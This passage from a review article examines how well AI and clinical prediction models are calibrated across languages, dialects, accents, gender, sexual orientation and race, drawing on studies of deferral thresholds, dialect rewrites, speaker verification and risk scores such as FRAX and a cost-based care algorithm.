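| Tigrinya tweets, pooled threshold | 16.8% | 37.6% | 10.5% |

The classifier had not seen Oromo tweets in training. It labelled 9.3% of them itself and deferred the rest. Only 33.8% of its labels were correct, about what random guessing among three labels would achieve. The system still met its guaranteed error limit, because the limit counts errors as a share of all tweets, including deferred ones, and only about 6% of all Oromo tweets received a wrong label. A system that deferred 90% of its inputs could mislabel all the others and still meet the limit.

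With a guarantee of this kind, an operator knows how many mistakes to expect in total, but a speaker of Oromo learns almost nothing about whether a particular automatic label is right. The 95% target that Du and colleagues used is stricter because it limits errors among the accepted answers. With a threshold set for Oromo, the classifier deferred 96.8% of Oromo tweets, which is reasonable for a model that can't interpret the language.

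In Somali, the separate threshold was stricter than necessary. Only 3.2% of articles received a wrong automatic label, below the promised limit of 10%. The other sets that missed the correct label were empty or contained more than one label, so those articles went to a person. An operator who only wants to limit wrong automatic labels could probably defer fewer than 43% of Somali articles. Conformal risk control, a related method, directly limits the share of articles that receive a wrong automatic label.

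Coverage also depends on where the labelled examples come from. When Vangala and Vangala calibrated on the tweet dataset's official development set and tested on its official test set, coverage in Moroccan Arabic was 79.8% even with a separate threshold. It was 90% when they mixed the two sets and split them at random.

Some researchers doubt that equal coverage is the right goal when people see the prediction sets. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) argues that equal coverage concerns only the sets, which are an intermediate tool, while fairness depends on the decisions that follow. In experiments with people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) found that equalising coverage made outcomes less fair. This is probably because groups for which prediction is harder then get larger sets, which are less helpful to the person deciding.

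### Unequal acceptance in commercial interfaces

Yao and colleagues tested decision interfaces from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity on 1,000 requests to a voice assistant, each in 51 languages. The models chose among 59 intents, such as setting an alarm, and the software accepted answers with a confidence of at least 90%. For "hey siri what's the time", OpenAI's gpt-6-luna chose the right intent with 98% confidence in English, 52% in Swahili and 30% in Javanese, so the software accepted only the English answer.

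| | gpt-6-luna | Microsoft-Decision-1 | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, English | 59% | 75% | 78% |
| Acceptance rate, Swahili | 36% | 41% | 48% |
| Acceptance rate, Javanese | 27% | 47% | 55% |
| Errors among accepted answers, English | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Errors among accepted answers, worst language | 8.1% | 7.0% | 8.2% |
| Right answers deferred, share of English requests | 22% | 16% | 13% |
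| Right answers deferred, share of Swahili requests | 32% | 33% | 24% |

Here the main harm to Swahili speakers was delay. Errors among accepted answers stayed fairly low in every language, but between a quarter and a third of Swahili requests went to a person even though the model had answered correctly. The ECE of gpt-6-luna didn't reveal this, because it was within 1.8 points of the English figure in every language.

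Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the confidence threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. By the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, a calibrated model that is less accurate outside English should show some of this gap. Yao and colleagues tried to correct for this by recalculating acceptance as if 75% of answers were right in every language, and English still led by 6.9 to 9.0 points. But they kept each language's own acceptance rates for right and wrong answers, which also depend on accuracy, so the adjustment may not remove the whole effect.

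The gap persists when the non-English requests are originals rather than translations. Yao and colleagues also tested 622 requests written by speakers of 16 African languages in those languages, along with human translations into English. Among requests that a model got right in both languages, the English versions still passed the threshold 25 to 33 percentage points more often.

Setting a separate threshold for each language didn't equalise acceptance rates. When Yao and colleagues set each language's threshold for a 5% error rate among accepted answers, the acceptance rate in English was 17 to 19 points above the average of the other languages. They also applied the conformal method of Vangala and Vangala to gpt-6-luna, using a smaller set of requests. Separate thresholds raised coverage to the target in every language, but the share of requests that the system handled by itself fell from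 27% to 7% in Swahili and rose from 53% to 56% in English. Part of the drop occurred because gpt-6-luna rounded its probabilities to two decimals. With another way of scoring the answers, English's lead over the lowest language in this share grew from 30 to 35 points, rather than to 51.

### Translating the input

An operator can also translate each request into English first. Yao and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 mini, a small language model, and almost closed the gap at the 90% threshold. Among requests answered correctly in both languages, the English lead fell to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. In Swahili, Microsoft's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 72%, and its error rate among accepted answers fell from 5.2% to 4.8%. The error rate rose for the other two interfaces, for example from 5.8% to 7.1% for gpt-6-luna.

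The requests were originally in English, so a translator might recover the original wording. It did so for 18% of requests, but excluding them hardly changed the result.

Even after translation, with each language's threshold set for a 5% error rate, the acceptance rate in English was 7 to 14 percentage points above the average of the other languages. Khmer had the lowest rate in all three interfaces, between 45% and 60%.

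Fadli and colleagues had less success translating regional languages into Indonesian with the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, an open translation model. Translation made Jev less accurate in 6 of 13 cases. It helped most in Buginese, where Jev was weakest, raising accuracy by 11.7 points. Giving Jev the original Indonesian sentences, from which people had translated the Buginese ones, raised accuracy by 37.2 points, so a better translation model could have helped much more. Translation seems worthwhile when the translation model handles the language much better than the decision model does. An operator can check this on a sample, but also has to allow for the cost and delay of the extra step.

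### Sending uncertain queries to another model

Many systems answer with a small, cheap model first and defer to a larger one, rather than to a person, if confidence is low. This usually helps the user, because the larger model is more often right. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, studied this kind of deferral in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, using three pairs of models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on three tasks. They ranked the queries from all four languages together and sent the less confident half to the larger model.

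On average, the larger model received 44% of English queries and 51–53% of those in the other languages. In the most extreme of the nine combinations of task and model pair, the share it received differed by 30 points between languages. Compared with sending it half the queries in each language, this allocation lowered English accuracy by 1.35 points and raised accuracy in the other languages by 0.3 to 0.6 points. English accuracy was still at least 9 points higher than that of the other languages, so the extra computing mostly went where it was more needed.

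In three of the nine combinations, however, Bangla had the fewest queries sent on, even though the models were less accurate in Bangla than in English on average. Equal quotas would prevent this, and they made no detectable difference to overall accuracy in seven of the nine combinations.

The approach also depends on whether low confidence identifies the mistakes that a larger model would correct. On a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, low confidence identified these mistakes barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 51%. Even among the fifth of answers in which the small models were most confident, 63% to 86% were wrong. Most current assistants use far larger models, whose confidence may be more informative.

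The second model doesn't have to be larger. Fadli and colleagues sent Jev's least confident 30% of emotion decisions to IndoBERT, a small Indonesian model they had trained on 3,000 labelled sentences in each regional language. On macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts each emotion equally, Jev alone scored 62.9% and IndoBERT alone 64.7%. Together they scored 67.6%, because they made different mistakes. Sending the same share to a much larger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave 66.2%. Claude Opus 5.5 alone scored 77.0% on a sample of the same sentences, but it cost several hundred times as much per decision as Jev.

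## Comparisons by dialect, accent and stated identity

People who write in the same language can also get different results from the same confidence threshold, for example because they use a dialect or because a medical question mentions the patient's religion. Researchers test for this by comparing a model's answers and confidence on pairs of questions that differ only in dialect or in one added sentence about a person's identity. The right answer is the same for both questions, so a consistent difference must come from the change.

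The design's artificial edits may not resemble what people write. Any edit can also change a model's output, so a test that adds "The patient identifies as homosexual" to a question needs to be compared with both the original question and a version that says "heterosexual" instead.

### Accuracy on dialect questions

Most matched studies of dialect measure accuracy but not confidence. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (Pan, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used the program Multi-VALUE to rewrite about 35,000 questions using the grammar of several varieties of English. In African American English, for example, "She is always studying" becomes "She always be studying". The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models tested.

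| Variety | Yes-or-no questions | Science questions | MMLU exam questions | Right MMLU answers that stayed right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% | – |
| Chicano | 87.2% | 97.6% | 65.4% | 95.2% |
| African American | 85.8% | 97.0% | 69.2% | 92.3% |
| Indian | 85.4% | 96.5% | 68.8% | 90.8% |
| Singaporean | 84.6% | 96.1% | 68.7% | 88.8% |

The paper's headline figure, a loss of up to 20%, counts only questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English. This exaggerates the effect, because some of those answers were lucky guesses that any rewording could change. Gemma 2B, the weakest model, scored 34.1% on MMLU in both standard and Singaporean English, yet only 78.4% of its correct answers in standard English stayed correct in Singaporean English.

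The 6.1-point loss for Chicano English on MMLU is misleading for a different reason, because it compares accuracy on different sets of questions. Multi-VALUE altered only 6,772 questions for that variety, while the standard English figure covers 11,672. Since 95.2% of the right answers stayed right, accuracy on the same questions can't have fallen by more than 4.8 points, and the rest of the gap comes from the difference in questions.

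GPT-4o mini lost 1.6 to 3.1 points of accuracy in Singaporean English, where the program altered nearly every question. If its confidence stayed the same, its overconfidence grew by that amount. The language studies found larger losses in the hardest cases, such as the 7.8 points that decision models lost in Tamil. But the loss may be larger with real dialect text. Pan and colleagues cite evidence that models do worse on African American English written by people than on Multi-VALUE's imitation of it.

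A few grammatical features cause much of the drop in accuracy. Pan and colleagues examined three: "it" in place of "there" (as in "it's some milk in the fridge"), a missing "is", and "y'all". On questions where one of these applied, that feature alone accounted for at least 45% of the drop. Developers might therefore be able to help speakers of several dialects at once by training models on a few constructions.

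*DialectLLM* (2026) tested whether models can tell which variety of English a user is writing. Even Claude Opus 4.1, a leading model in 2025, had difficulty. The paper argues that a model that can't distinguish Nigerian from Philippine English can't reliably understand the user's request. That claim seems too strong, since people often understand a speaker whose accent they can't place.

### Probabilities for African American and Standard American English

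In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) examined probabilities. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, which crowdworkers had rewritten in Standard American English without changing the meaning. Three models rated each version from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

For each trait and each possible rating $s$, the researchers compared the probability of that rating for the two versions, averaged over all tweets $t$ in the set $T$:

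$$Q = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \log \frac{P(s \mid t \text{ in African American English})}{P(s \mid t \text{ in Standard American English})}.$$

A positive $Q$ means that the rating is more probable for the African American English version. In Llama 3.1 8B, $Q$ was 0.50 for the lowest rating on being articulate, so that rating was about 1.6 times as probable when the tweet was in African American English. On most positive traits, the model assigned more probability to low ratings for the African American English version and to high ratings for the standard one.

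The probabilities differed even on traits where the two versions usually received similar final ratings. Kondapally and colleagues describe this as a difference in confidence, and warn that it could affect software that ranks job candidates by model confidence. The experiment shows that a model's probabilities can change with dialect when the meaning stays the same, although some of the change could come from spelling or tone, because the standard versions are rewritten text and the African American ones are original tweets. It can't show that the model is miscalibrated in either dialect, because the ratings have no right answer and so there is no accuracy to compare the probabilities with.

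The differences in ratings grew when the models rated both versions side by side. In DeepSeek-V3, the average size of the difference, in standard deviations, rose by 52%. Testing a model on one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias in software that compares people directly. Training Llama to give both versions the same rating reduced the gap on some traits but widened it on others, including intelligence.

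### A contrary result on Indian English

In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki measured calibration on dialect text in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They tested Jev, the commercial decision model that Fadli and colleagues tried on Indonesian languages, and 21 other models on tasks such as detecting emotion, humour or misinformation. One task was to identify which grammatical feature of Indian English a passage contained. Before the test, they registered a prediction that Jev's calibration would be worse on this task than on its others.

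Jev was better calibrated on Indian English than on most of its other tasks that used single utterances. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 6.3% on Indian English, compared with a median of 15.7% on the seven other tasks. Of the answers Jev gave with at least 90% confidence, 92% were right. The Indian English task had only 266 items, but that doesn't weaken the finding much, because small samples tend to make ECE too high. Even a perfectly calibrated model would probably show an ECE of roughly 5% on so few items.

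This is good evidence that dialect text doesn't always harm calibration. The researchers warn that "one test on one dialect cannot certify fairness", and they ask for a fuller audit before anyone makes claims about equity. The comparison is also between different tasks, not between two versions of the same text. Recognising a feature of Indian English is a task about the dialect itself, but most people who write in Indian English are asking about something else.

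The results for the other models suggest that calibration depends heavily on the task. The second-lowest ECE on the dialect task was 18.1%. Anthropic's Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5 had median ECEs of 6.6% to 7.5% across all the evaluation tasks, so all three were much worse calibrated than usual on Indian English. They reported their confidence in words, while Jev returned probabilities directly, which may explain part of the difference. Testing whether dialect itself has an effect would require giving the same models matched questions in Indian and standard English and recording their confidence in both.

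### Accents in speech systems

Research on speech had measured calibration separately from ranking across accents several years earlier. Speaker verification software checks whether two recordings are of the same person, for example before giving a caller access to a bank account. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2022) tested 12 of these systems on English recordings of 159 men from nine countries. The researchers selected recordings of similar quality and cut them to the same length, but the speakers said different things, so the test isn't strictly matched.

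The speaker verification systems that Estevez and Ferrer tested output a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the two recordings are if the same person is speaking in both than if different people are. With the costs they assigned to each kind of error, a calibrated system should accept a match when the ratio exceeds 19 to 1. They measured the quality of the scores for each accent before and after applying the best linear rescaling for that accent. The improvement shows how much of the error was due to poor calibration rather than poor ranking.

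The scores ranked matching pairs above non-matching ones about equally well in every accent. Calibration was much worse for French, Italian, Spanish and Indian accents, which were rare in the training data. German and Canadian accents were also rare, but their calibration suffered little, perhaps because they sound more like British and American ones. Poor calibration mainly led to more false alarms, in which the software treats two different people as the same person. A bank using a single threshold would therefore give customers with the affected accents less protection from impostors, and a forensic laboratory would be more likely to match an innocent suspect.

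Giving each nationality equal weight in training removed most of the calibration error without making the scores worse for common accents. But when the researchers left Indian speakers out of the balanced training data, the improvement for Indian accents disappeared, so the method needs recordings from every accent it is meant to help. The systems are old, so the paper's numbers may not apply to current ones. *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems Across Accent and Gender* (Estevez and Ferrer, 2023) extended the comparison to gender.

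*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of over 400 studies of speech systems, reports that voices change with age and illness, which can make verification software reject an account's real owner. It also reports that telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's. Either effect could shift a system's scores for one group, as a rare accent does, though the harm to older people is being locked out of their accounts rather than being exposed to impostors.

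Many recent speech studies report accuracy or word errors. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) uses a properly matched dataset, in which about 26,000 recordings come from Americans of different backgrounds reading the same sentences, but its main measure is the share of words transcribed wrongly. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) tested two commercial voice assistants on spoken questions:

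| Speaker's accent | OpenAI gpt-realtime-2 | Google gemini-3.1-flash-live |
|---|---|---|
| General American | 93.8% right | 94.6% right |
| Indian English | 91.2% | 92.5% |
| Spanish | 89.6% | 91.2% |
| Mandarin | 88.1% | 89.8% |

If gpt-realtime-2 were equally confident with every accent, its overconfidence would be 5.7 points higher for speakers with a Mandarin accent than for those with a General American one. Its confidence may well fall when it has trouble recognizing the speech, which would make the difference smaller.

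### One sentence about a patient

In the dialect tests, the group member is the person asking, whereas in medical tests it is usually the person being asked about. In *Calibrated?*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) took 2,364 questions from a set based on the American medical licensing exam and added one sentence to each, such as "The patient identifies as homosexual" or "The patient is Muslim". They excluded questions on psychiatry and those that already mentioned sexual orientation or religion, so the added sentence should not change the right answer.

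Nine models answered each version ten times. The researchers computed confidence from how the ten answers were spread over the four options. If $p$ is that distribution and $H(p)$ its entropy, a measure of how spread out it is, the confidence is

$$c = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log 4}.$$

Ten identical answers give a confidence of 100%, but if only nine agree, the formula gives 77% rather than 90%. The scale isn't a natural estimate of the chance of being right, so a model's ECE on the original questions is hard to interpret. Changes in ECE between versions of the same question are more informative, and the table shows them for four of the models.

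| | GPT-5.1 | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1 mini | OpenBioLLM-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original question | 89.21% | 84.31% | 78.43% | 77.44% |
| Accuracy change, "heterosexual" | −0.80 points | −1.74 | −1.40 | −2.65 |
| Accuracy change, "homosexual" | −1.35 points | −2.92 | −3.05 | −7.21 |
| Confidence change, "homosexual" | −1.27 points | −2.56 | −0.13 | −5.49 |
| Brier score change, "heterosexual" | −1.6% | +13.6% | +9.0% | +13.5% |
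| Brier score change, "homosexual" | +6.0% | +29.3% | +10.8% | +32.0% |
| ECE, original question | 5.53% | 4.88% | 9.84% | 5.03% |
| ECE change, "heterosexual" | −0.28 points | +1.13 | +0.96 | +0.26 |
| ECE change, "homosexual" | +0.01 points | +1.85 | +1.49 | +1.87 |

Testoni and Calixto call the result a "calibration crisis", mainly because of the Brier scores, but a Brier score also gets worse when accuracy falls. As a rough guide, a drop in accuracy as large as Llama's would add about 15% to the Brier score of a calibrated model that gave every answer the same confidence. That is about half of the 29% increase they measured for Llama. For GPT-5.1, the same calculation gives 11%, more than the 6% they measured. Lower accuracy could therefore explain the whole change in GPT-5.1's Brier score, which is consistent with its unchanged ECE.

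The researchers acknowledge in an appendix that the Brier score doesn't measure only calibration, and they report ECE there. Adding "homosexual" raised ECE by an average of 1.6 points across the nine models, compared with 0.5 points for "heterosexual", and the increase was larger in every model. The word therefore seems to worsen calibration by about 1 point beyond the effect of adding any sentence about orientation. The three sentences about religion raised ECE by only 0.3 to 0.4 points on average.

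The paper also concludes that combining orientation with religion often makes the harm worse. This is true of accuracy in some models, but not of average ECE. ECE rose by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 points when the sentence described the patient as homosexual and also as Catholic, Muslim or atheist, slightly less than for "homosexual" alone.

Confidence usually fell along with accuracy, which limited the damage to calibration. GPT-4.1 mini was an exception, losing 3 points of accuracy with almost no change in confidence. An operator who sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would miss most of the additional errors.

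Testoni and Calixto checked whether their wording caused the effect. Replacing "homosexual" with "gay" gave similar results. Moving the information into the opening sentence, as in "A 45-year-old patient who identifies as homosexual", roughly halved the loss of accuracy in Llama-3.1-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B. This may be because a fact placed just before the question looks like a clue.

Sexual orientation is statistically related to the risk of some diseases, so a model might be right to adjust its probabilities slightly, but this can't excuse errors where the symptoms already point to one diagnosis. In one case without answer options, GPT-5.1 correctly attributed a patient's kidney failure to liver disease, but switched to a kidney disease caused by HIV when the question described the patient as homosexual. Nothing else in the case suggested HIV, and the model's confidence stayed high.

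GPT-5.1 was much more overconfident overall when it had no answer options. Its average confidence was 90% and its accuracy 69%, a gap of about 21 points, which grew by only 1.5 points when the researchers added "homosexual". For patients of any orientation, this baseline overconfidence is a bigger problem than the increase. GPT-5.1 ran without its reasoning mode, and newer assistants that reason before answering may respond differently to the added sentence.

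### Pronouns and personas

Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, proposed a calibration measure for gender. They gave six small open models sentences such as "The lawyer stated that the legal case was won by him" and the same sentence with "her", and compared the probabilities of the two pronouns. The model's prediction counted as correct if it matched the pronoun that human annotators had judged to reflect the gender stereotype. The researchers computed ECE separately for sentences where the model predicted a male or a female pronoun, then averaged the two:

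$$\text{Gender-ECE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{ECE}_{\text{male}} + \text{ECE}_{\text{female}}).$$

The table shows three of the models on two sets of sentences, GenderLex and WinoBias.

| Model | GenderLex, male | GenderLex, female | GenderLex, Gender-ECE | WinoBias, male | WinoBias, female | WinoBias, Gender-ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.2% | 10.9% | 11.1% | 17.9% | 24.9% | 21.4% |
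| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2% | 16.2% | 10.7% | 25.9% | 12.1% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33.0% | 20.4% | 26.7% | 43.8% | 15.6% | 29.7% |

Gender-ECE averages the calibration errors for male and female pronouns, so it can't measure the disparity between them. On GenderLex, Llama and Qwen2.5 have almost the same Gender-ECE, although Llama's errors are equal for both genders and Qwen2.5's error is three times as large for female pronouns as for male ones. Separate errors for each gender are more useful, but they depend on the test sentences. Qwen2.5 is worse for female pronouns on GenderLex and for male pronouns on WinoBias.

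The definition of "correct" is a more serious problem, because a low error means that the model's probabilities match people's stereotypes. A model that gave "him" and "her" almost equal probability in every sentence would look badly calibrated if its slight preferences usually matched the annotators', even though equal probabilities may be the fairest response. Gender-ECE therefore doesn't show whether a model's factual answers are equally well calibrated for women and men.

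In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) told Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o to answer science questions with factual answers while playing different roles, such as an expert, a layman, a woman or a person over 55. In a separate prompt, each model estimated how many of ten questions it would get right in that role.

Accuracy hardly changed with the role the model played, so almost any change in confidence also changed calibration. All three models were more confident when playing an expert and less confident when playing a layman. Llama and Claude were also less confident when playing a woman than a man, and less confident when playing someone aged 18–24 or over 55 than someone in between. GPT-4o showed little difference by gender, race or age. The results on race are unclear because the paper describes the Asian persona as more confident than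 the others in one place and as underconfident in another.

These roles describe the model, not its user, so the experiment doesn't show that a real woman would get less confident answers. The results apply more directly to developers, who often begin their instructions by telling a model that it is an expert. In these models, that raised stated confidence without improving the answers. Developers should set any confidence threshold using the same instructions as the finished product.

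### Calibration for real users

The main gap in this evidence is that none of these experiments compares a chatbot's confidence with its accuracy on questions that people of different backgrounds actually asked. Besides dialect, real users differ in what they ask about, how much detail they give and how they spell. A matched test removes these other differences to isolate the effect of dialect, so it can't show how well calibrated the model is for the people who speak that dialect.

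*Beyond Global Metrics* (2025), a study of software that detects voice disorders, comes closer because it used recordings of real people and compared scores by age and gender. After a single calibration for everyone, the software rated most healthy older people as more likely to have a disorder than not. Calibrating each group separately corrected this, but the new scores for most groups were close to neutral. They provided very little information about whether a person had a disorder, less than the original scores had suggested.

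A similar study of a chatbot would need questions from users who had agreed to report their background, and expert-checked answers. Researchers could then have people rewrite each question in standard English and test the chatbot on both versions. The original questions would show how calibration differs between groups in practice, and comparing those results with results from the rewritten questions would show how much of the difference comes from dialect. Yao and colleagues' test of requests written in African languages had a similar design but compared acceptance rates instead of calibration.

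## Clinical risk scores checked against patient outcomes

Medical research has the evidence about real people that chatbot studies lack. Hospitals and insurers record who later has a heart attack, breaks a bone or dies, so researchers can compare predicted risks with what happened to patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. Most of these predictions come from statistical models with a fixed list of inputs, such as age and blood pressure, rather than from language models, so the size of their errors is a poor guide to the size of a chatbot's. They are still relevant because they also output probabilities, doctors often act when a probability passes a threshold, and errors in different groups can cancel out in the overall figures.

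### A score calibrated to cost

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered others in the top 45%.

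The score was well calibrated to the cost of care for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 in the following year and white patients' care cost $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff for automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. They also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, so the difference wasn't only in which diagnoses doctors had recorded.

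The algorithm predicted how much a patient would cost, which its developers used as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination by doctors.

A simple model shows how calibration to the wrong target hides such a disparity. Let $C$ be a patient's cost, $H$ the number of chronic conditions and $k_g$ the average cost per condition in group $g$. If the score $r$ is calibrated to cost in every group, then

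$$E[C \mid r, g] = r \quad \text{and} \quad E[H \mid r, g] = \frac{r}{k_g}.$$

Suppose each condition costs $1,000 a year in white patients and $800 in Black patients. A predicted cost of $4,000 then means four conditions in a white patient and five in a Black patient, even though the prediction is right for both.

The algorithm had this problem even though it didn't use race as an input. Recalibrating it by race against the same cost data, even with multicalibration, would hardly have helped, because the score already matched costs in both groups.

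Changing the target did help. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without race, to predict different outcomes. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
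| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients selected, to 26.7%. The paper's abstract gives a larger change, from 17.7% to 46.5%, but that comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients selected by the original algorithm with sicker Black patients until those at the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used patients' actual health, which is not known when a score is calculated, so 26.7% is a better guide to what a new model could achieve.

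Human review corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. Systems that defer to a person may therefore remain biased if a biased score chooses and ranks the cases that person reviews.

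The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. Changing the prediction target to a combination of cost and health reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

### Correcting heart and fracture scores for many groups

A risk score can target the right outcome and still predict it inaccurately. *Accuracy of the atherosclerotic cardiovascular risk equation* describes a large study in which the Pooled Cohort Equations, an American formula for the risk of heart attack and stroke, overestimated risk for almost everyone. Among people with a predicted five-year risk of 5% or more, only 1.85% had an event. The overestimate was similar across sexes, ethnic groups and income levels, so a single correction for everyone would have removed most of it.

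A single correction isn't enough when groups have different errors. In *Addressing bias in prediction models by improving subpopulation calibration*, Barda, Yona and colleagues (2021) applied the Pooled Cohort Equations to 1,021,041 patients of Clalit, an Israeli health insurer, and FRAX, a tool for predicting fractures, to 1,116,324. They combined age, sex, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and immigration history to define hundreds of groups, then applied a version of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' multicalibration algorithm.

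They measured calibration in each group as the ratio between average predicted risk and the actual event rate, where 1 is perfect. The figures below come from an earlier summary of the work, *Addressing Fairness in Prediction Models by Improving Subpopulation Calibration* (2019).

| | Heart score, before | Heart score, after | Fracture score, before | Fracture score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
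| A fifth of groups had a ratio below | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| A fifth of groups had a ratio above | 1.49 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.03 |

After an adjustment to local data but before the correction, both scores looked well calibrated overall, with calibration ratios of 1.01 and 0.99. But in two-fifths of the groups, the heart score's predictions differed from the actual event rate by a factor of at least 1.2. The correction reduced the variance of the ratios across groups by 98.8% for the heart score and 94.3% for the fracture score. It did not worsen overall ranking, and AUROC rose by 0.12% and 0.31%, respectively.

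Errors like these matter because doctors often decide whether to treat a patient by comparing the patient's estimated risk with a fixed threshold. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) gives an example with 50 men and 50 women, in which a model assigns everyone a risk of either 80% or 20%. Both figures are right on average. But ten of the men with a score of 80% have a true risk of 40%, and ten of the women with a score of 20% have a true risk of 60%. If doctors treat everyone with a score above 50%, they make the wrong decision for all 20 of these patients.

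The Israeli result is strong evidence that the correction works when there is plenty of data. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* (Tseng, Holbrook and colleagues, 2026) reports that each group had at least 5,000 members and that the researchers tested the correction on patients whose data they hadn't used to fit it. However, all the patients came from the same insurer. The study was retrospective, so it doesn't show whether patients would have received better treatment.

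*Multiaccuracy for Subpopulation Calibration Over Distribution Shift in Medical Prediction Models* (Kapash, Barda and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such a correction still works on patients unlike those used to make it. The study used a weaker version, which requires predictions to be right on average in each group but not at every level of risk. In two experiments, one simulating a change of place and time and the other simulating migration, this version reduced the average calibration error across groups by 71.8%.

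Simpler corrections can overshoot. *The ARIC predictive model reliably predicted risk of type II diabetes* tested three published diabetes scores on 1,401 people in an Asian cohort, 7.8% of whom developed the disease. One score, from the Framingham study in the United States, predicted 2.0% before recalibration and 16.9% after it.

### Recent checks, including language models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find calibration gaps of varying size between patient groups. The model in *CardioMeta* (2026), which predicts diabetes, high blood pressure and cardiovascular disease, had an ECE of 3.1% for people aged 65 and over and 2.0% for those under 45. Its ECE was also higher for people on lower incomes (2.9%) than on higher incomes (2.1%). These differences are small, and part of the age gap may arise because these diseases are more common in older people, which makes the same proportional error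 larger in percentage points.

*Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* found errors of a similar size in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Predictions were off by 2.4 percentage points on average for Black patients and by 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients whose race was recorded as "Other or Unknown". The paper flags both groups for recalibration before anyone uses the model, but calls the estimates exploratory because it tested many groups.

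*Same Hospital, Different Outcome* reports on a model of deaths after stroke, fitted to 487 patients in northern Israel. The model predicted 25.4 deaths among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died, and 15.6 among Arab patients, of whom 10 died. These errors cancelled out, so the predicted total matched the actual total of 41. With so few deaths, the error in each group could be due to chance, though the difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

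Other models show no such gap. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* found that the number of events matched the prediction almost exactly for Black, white, female and male patients. But the average error across levels of risk was slightly higher for Black patients, at 1.5 points compared with 0.8 to 1.2 for the other groups, a difference that group averages alone would not show.

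*EQUITRIAGE* (2026) had five language models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1, rate the urgency of emergency cases based on real hospital records. The researchers then compared how often women and men with the same urgency rating had been admitted to hospital, been transferred or died. The largest gap at any urgency level was between 1.3 and 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, within the 3-point limit they had set in advance.

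DeepSeek-V3.1 had one of the two smallest gaps, but when the researchers changed only the patient's sex, it showed the strongest bias in one direction of all five models. A matched test and a check against outcomes can therefore give conflicting results for the same model. Admission is also a doctor's decision, not a direct measure of illness. If doctors admit women less readily than equally ill men, a model could match admission rates for both sexes and still underestimate how ill women are, much as the American algorithm did with cost.

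### The dispute over race in a fracture score

If groups have different risks, including group membership in a score can improve its calibration, but critics object when the group is a race. One disputed example is the American version of FRAX, which estimates the chance of a fracture within ten years. Compared with a white woman who has the same risk factors, it estimates about 0.43 times the risk for a Black woman, 0.50 times for an Asian woman and 0.53 times for a Hispanic woman.

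*The American Society for Bone and Mineral Research Task Force* (2024) recommended removing this adjustment and warned that using race in clinical algorithms may contribute to unequal health. In *Task force report identifies lack of diversity*, the society explains that race reflects a mixture of socioeconomic, political, geographic and environmental factors. Non-white patients in the United States already receive worse care for osteoporosis, and a lower score makes it harder for them to qualify for treatment.

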